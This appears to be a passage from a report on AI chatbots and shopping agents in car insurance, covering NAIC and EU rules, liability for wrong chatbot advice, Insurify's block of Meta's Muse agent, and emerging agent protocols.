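| AI Risk Evaluation Supplement | Help state examiners assess how insurers use and control AI | Pilot, widened in September 2026 |
| Framework for outside data and models | Oversee suppliers of pricing and underwriting tools to property and casualty insurers | Draft under discussion in August 2026 |
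| Revised privacy regulation | Update the rules on consumers' financial and health information | Comments under discussion in August 2026 |
| Model law on AI | Give states a common text to adopt | Next steps discussed in September 2025 |

Steadman, Walker and colleagues, in *National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) Spring 2026 Meeting Summary*, report that 11 or 12 states were testing the first project, then called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, in examinations of insurers' finances and treatment of customers. Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* reports that the NAIC was moving towards publishing the tool for comment. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* describes the September expansion.

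The August stages come from NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). The public had 28 days, until 5 August, to comment on the draft framework for outside suppliers. The discussion of a model law appears in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025). A finished model law would take effect only in the states that adopted it.

These projects mainly concern an insurer's own systems and suppliers. An examiner could use the new supplement to ask how an insurer tests the model that sets its prices, but the supplement would not settle whether ChatGPT may recommend that insurer to a driver.

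### The European rules for Tuio

Tuio sells in Spain under national rules that implement the EU's Insurance Distribution Directive of 2016. A distributor registered in its home country can sell in other member states after notifying its home regulator, without a separate licence for each country.

The directive covers more activities than the American model act. Advising on insurance, proposing a policy and preparing a contract can all count as distribution. So can a price comparison if the customer can buy a policy through it, directly or indirectly. An app that shows prices and sends customers to a website to buy could therefore fall under the directive, even though customers don't pay in the chat. A distributor must establish what the customer needs, propose only policies consistent with those needs, and provide a short standard document about the cover.

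The single European framework makes it easier for insurers to expand abroad, but member states can add stricter rules, and insurers still have to deal with different languages and contract laws. Divine calls the framework a "luxury" for Tuio, but it cannot explain why Tuio was able to launch its app so early, since the app served only Spain.

### Who is responsible for bad advice?

If a chatbot wrongly tells a driver that a policy pays for a rental car after a crash, and the driver buys the policy and later has a crash, the driver's chances of recovering the money depend partly on whose service gave the answer.

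If the promise came from an insurer's own app, the driver would most obviously pursue the insurer. The insurer may also be answerable if the promise came from a licensed agent such as Insurify. Under a rule in the New Mexico Register (2018), a licensed producer appointed by an insurer counts as the insurer's agent in a dispute between the insurer and a customer. Similarly, under the Colorado statute on CounselStack, a producer that solicits an application for an insurer represents the insurer, not the customer. The driver could then argue that the insurer should honour its agent's promise, and might also have a claim against the agent.

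These rules do not help a driver who got the same wrong answer from a general chatbot whose owner has no licence or appointment. Husch Blackwell says it is unclear what recourse that driver would have. State regulators could investigate whether the chatbot's owner had broken insurance law, but a penalty would not necessarily compensate the driver.

Fault is even harder to assign with a ChatGPT plugin such as Insurify's, because Insurify supplies the data and OpenAI's model writes the answer. If the data showed no rental cover and the model wrote that the policy included it, Insurify could blame OpenAI. If the data was wrong, the fault would be Insurify's or the insurer's. To tell which had happened, the driver would need a copy of the conversation and probably the server's records. Some of this evidence may survive even after a user deletes a chat, since Husch Blackwell mentions a federal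 case in which a court ordered an AI company to preserve its outputs, including deleted ones.

App makers try to reduce the risk with disclaimers. In its directory entry, as quoted by Carrier Management, Tuio described its app as being for "informational and exploration purposes only" and required customers to verify the details on its site before it issued a policy. Verification gives customers a chance to read the real terms and helps the seller argue that they should have relied on those terms rather than on the chat. Sellers may therefore want to keep purchases on their own websites even if OpenAI eventually allows payment in ChatGPT.

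### Why Insurify blocked Muse

The day after financial shares fell over fears about AI agents, Insurify (2026) announced a block on Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that Insurify objected because Muse took prices from the site and left out the coverage limits, deductibles, discounts, eligibility conditions and disclosures. A spokesperson argued that a quote is "an offer of coverage, not just a price".

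The missing details can change which policy is the better choice. In this invented example, a driver compares two policies that are identical apart from their price and deductible:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual premium | $1,100 | $1,200 |
| Deductible | $2,000 | $500 |
| Cost in a year without a claim | $1,100 | $1,200 |
| Cost in a year with one large claim | $3,100 | $1,700 |

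A list sorted by price would put Policy A first because it costs $100 a year less than Policy B. But the driver pays $1,500 more under Policy A for each large claim, so on average Policy B is cheaper for anyone who makes such a claim more than once every 15 years. A driver with no savings to cover the extra $1,500 might prefer Policy B even if their risk of a crash is lower than that.

Insurify also has a commercial reason to block Muse. If Muse collected prices from Insurify and then took the driver to the cheapest insurer's own website, Insurify would have done the comparison without earning a commission. Insurers might become less willing to supply quotes if those quotes appeared in lists ranked only by price. In his complaint to Hemenway, Giorgos Zacharia mentioned harm to insurers as well as consumers.

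Insurify's app had faced a similar criticism in February, when a reader who appeared to be an agent commented under Insurance Journal's *Insurify Starts App With ChatGPT to Allow Consumers to Shop for Insurance* (2026) that the app offered too few coverage options for a true comparison between insurers. An agent has a reason to dislike such an app, but the complaint fits the fact that the app gave only rough estimates at the time.

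The consumer protection argument is reasonable, but it is a better reason to require Muse to show the full quote than to keep Muse out. Insurify seemed to accept this, since it offered to work with Meta on a connection that met its standards for privacy, security and informed choice. The spokesperson said the same standard applied to "any agent, not just Muse" and that Insurify had no exclusive arrangement with ChatGPT.

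Hemenway's article contains no reply from Meta, so the description of what Muse left out comes only from Insurify. If Muse starts to explain deductibles and limits, as Insurify wants, Meta might need a licence or a licensed partner, because an agent that discusses a policy's terms and then obtains the policy for its user comes close to the model act's definition of negotiating.

MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also blocked Muse from its shopping site after Meta refused requests to remove the agent. Because this block applied to retail shopping, it suggests that companies have reasons other than insurance regulation to keep control of their customers.

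### A standard for shopping agents

On 6 October Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents for businesses, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, a planned open standard for connecting people's AI agents to companies. Their partners include Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and the mortgage company Rocket. Three days later Insurify (2026) announced that it was joining Sierra and other technology companies in developing the standard. This meant working with the company whose agent it had blocked 16 days earlier.

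Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, explains how a session would work. An agent can first connect as a guest, for example to check a shop's returns policy. If the task requires an account, the customer signs in through OAuth, a standard that gives software limited access to an account without sharing the password. The customer then chooses whether the agent can make changes or only read information. The company decides whether the agent uses its website, a direct data connection or the company's own AI agent.

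This could let an insurance marketplace deal with an identified agent that has its user's permission, instead of an unidentified program reading prices off a web page. The marketplace could send the agent the deductible and disclosures along with each price. But the agent might not show its user everything it receives, so the marketplace would still need terms of use and a way to enforce them.

The first version of the specification was due in October and would not cover payments, which Sierra listed as a possible later extension. Visa runs a rival protocol, and Stripe and Shopify have joined both. An insurer may therefore have to support more than one protocol.

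Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, points out that such a protocol can determine which agents get access without determining who pays for their mistakes. Neely also warns that a business could lose its relationship with customers if agents compare every offer in seconds. An agent's interests may also differ from its user's. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* names a "duty of loyalty" as one of three foundations for agents that buy things, along with authorisation and evaluation. An AI insurance agent that earned more from one insurer than another would have a reason to breach that duty, and signing in through OAuth would not reveal the conflict.

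Insurify launched its own AI Agent Gateway on 28 October, before the standard had matured, and promoted it as offering choice to consumers and protection to insurers (Insurify, 2026). *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Insurify and another American marketplace, The Zebra, had opened to personal AI agents with conditions by early December. Buddy, an insurance technology company, was letting agents get quotes, start cover and pay, though only in early access. Lemonade was preparing its own connection. The industry was competing over how to admit agents within about ten weeks of blocking one.

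### Prices that an AI agent cannot see

An insurer calculates each quote from the driver's details, so a shopping agent cannot look up every insurer's price in a public list. The agent has to submit those details and wait for a quote, either on an insurer's website or through a marketplace, which itself depends on insurers for quotes.

No marketplace covers everyone. Consumer Reports warns that comparison sites deal with different insurers, so a driver probably won't get the same set of quotes from any two of them. An AI agent has the same problem, as in this invented market:

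| Insurer | Annual price for the same cover | Where an agent can get the quote |
|---|---|---|
| North | $1,050 | Marketplace 1 |
| South | $1,120 | South's own website |
| East | $1,180 | Marketplaces 1 and 2 |
| West | $1,260 | Marketplace 2 |

An agent with access only to Marketplace 2 would recommend East at $1,180. If it could also access South, it would find a policy for $1,120. It would still miss North, the cheapest, until it gained access to Marketplace 1. A more capable model would not help, because it would not have the missing price either. An honest agent should therefore tell its user which insurers it could not check.

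Insurers differ in how much they would gain from giving AI agents access to their quotes. One with low prices could win customers cheaply, while one whose customers rarely shop around might prefer to stay out of comparisons. An insurer that refuses access loses little business while few people use AI agents, but it would lose much more if they handled a large share of shopping. However, early refusals could stop the agents from becoming useful enough to attract that many people, as may have happened with Google Compare.

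The technical barriers are falling in commercial insurance too. ACORD sets the industry's standard forms and data formats. Its *Insurance Industry Is Now Agentic AI-Ready with MCP Architecture* (2026) announces that ACORD's technology arm has connected its products to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. This could help an agent move the manufacturer's property records between systems. But there is no price for insuring the forty plants until underwriters have studied the risk and agreed to take a share, and they can decline to quote for an agent they don't trust.
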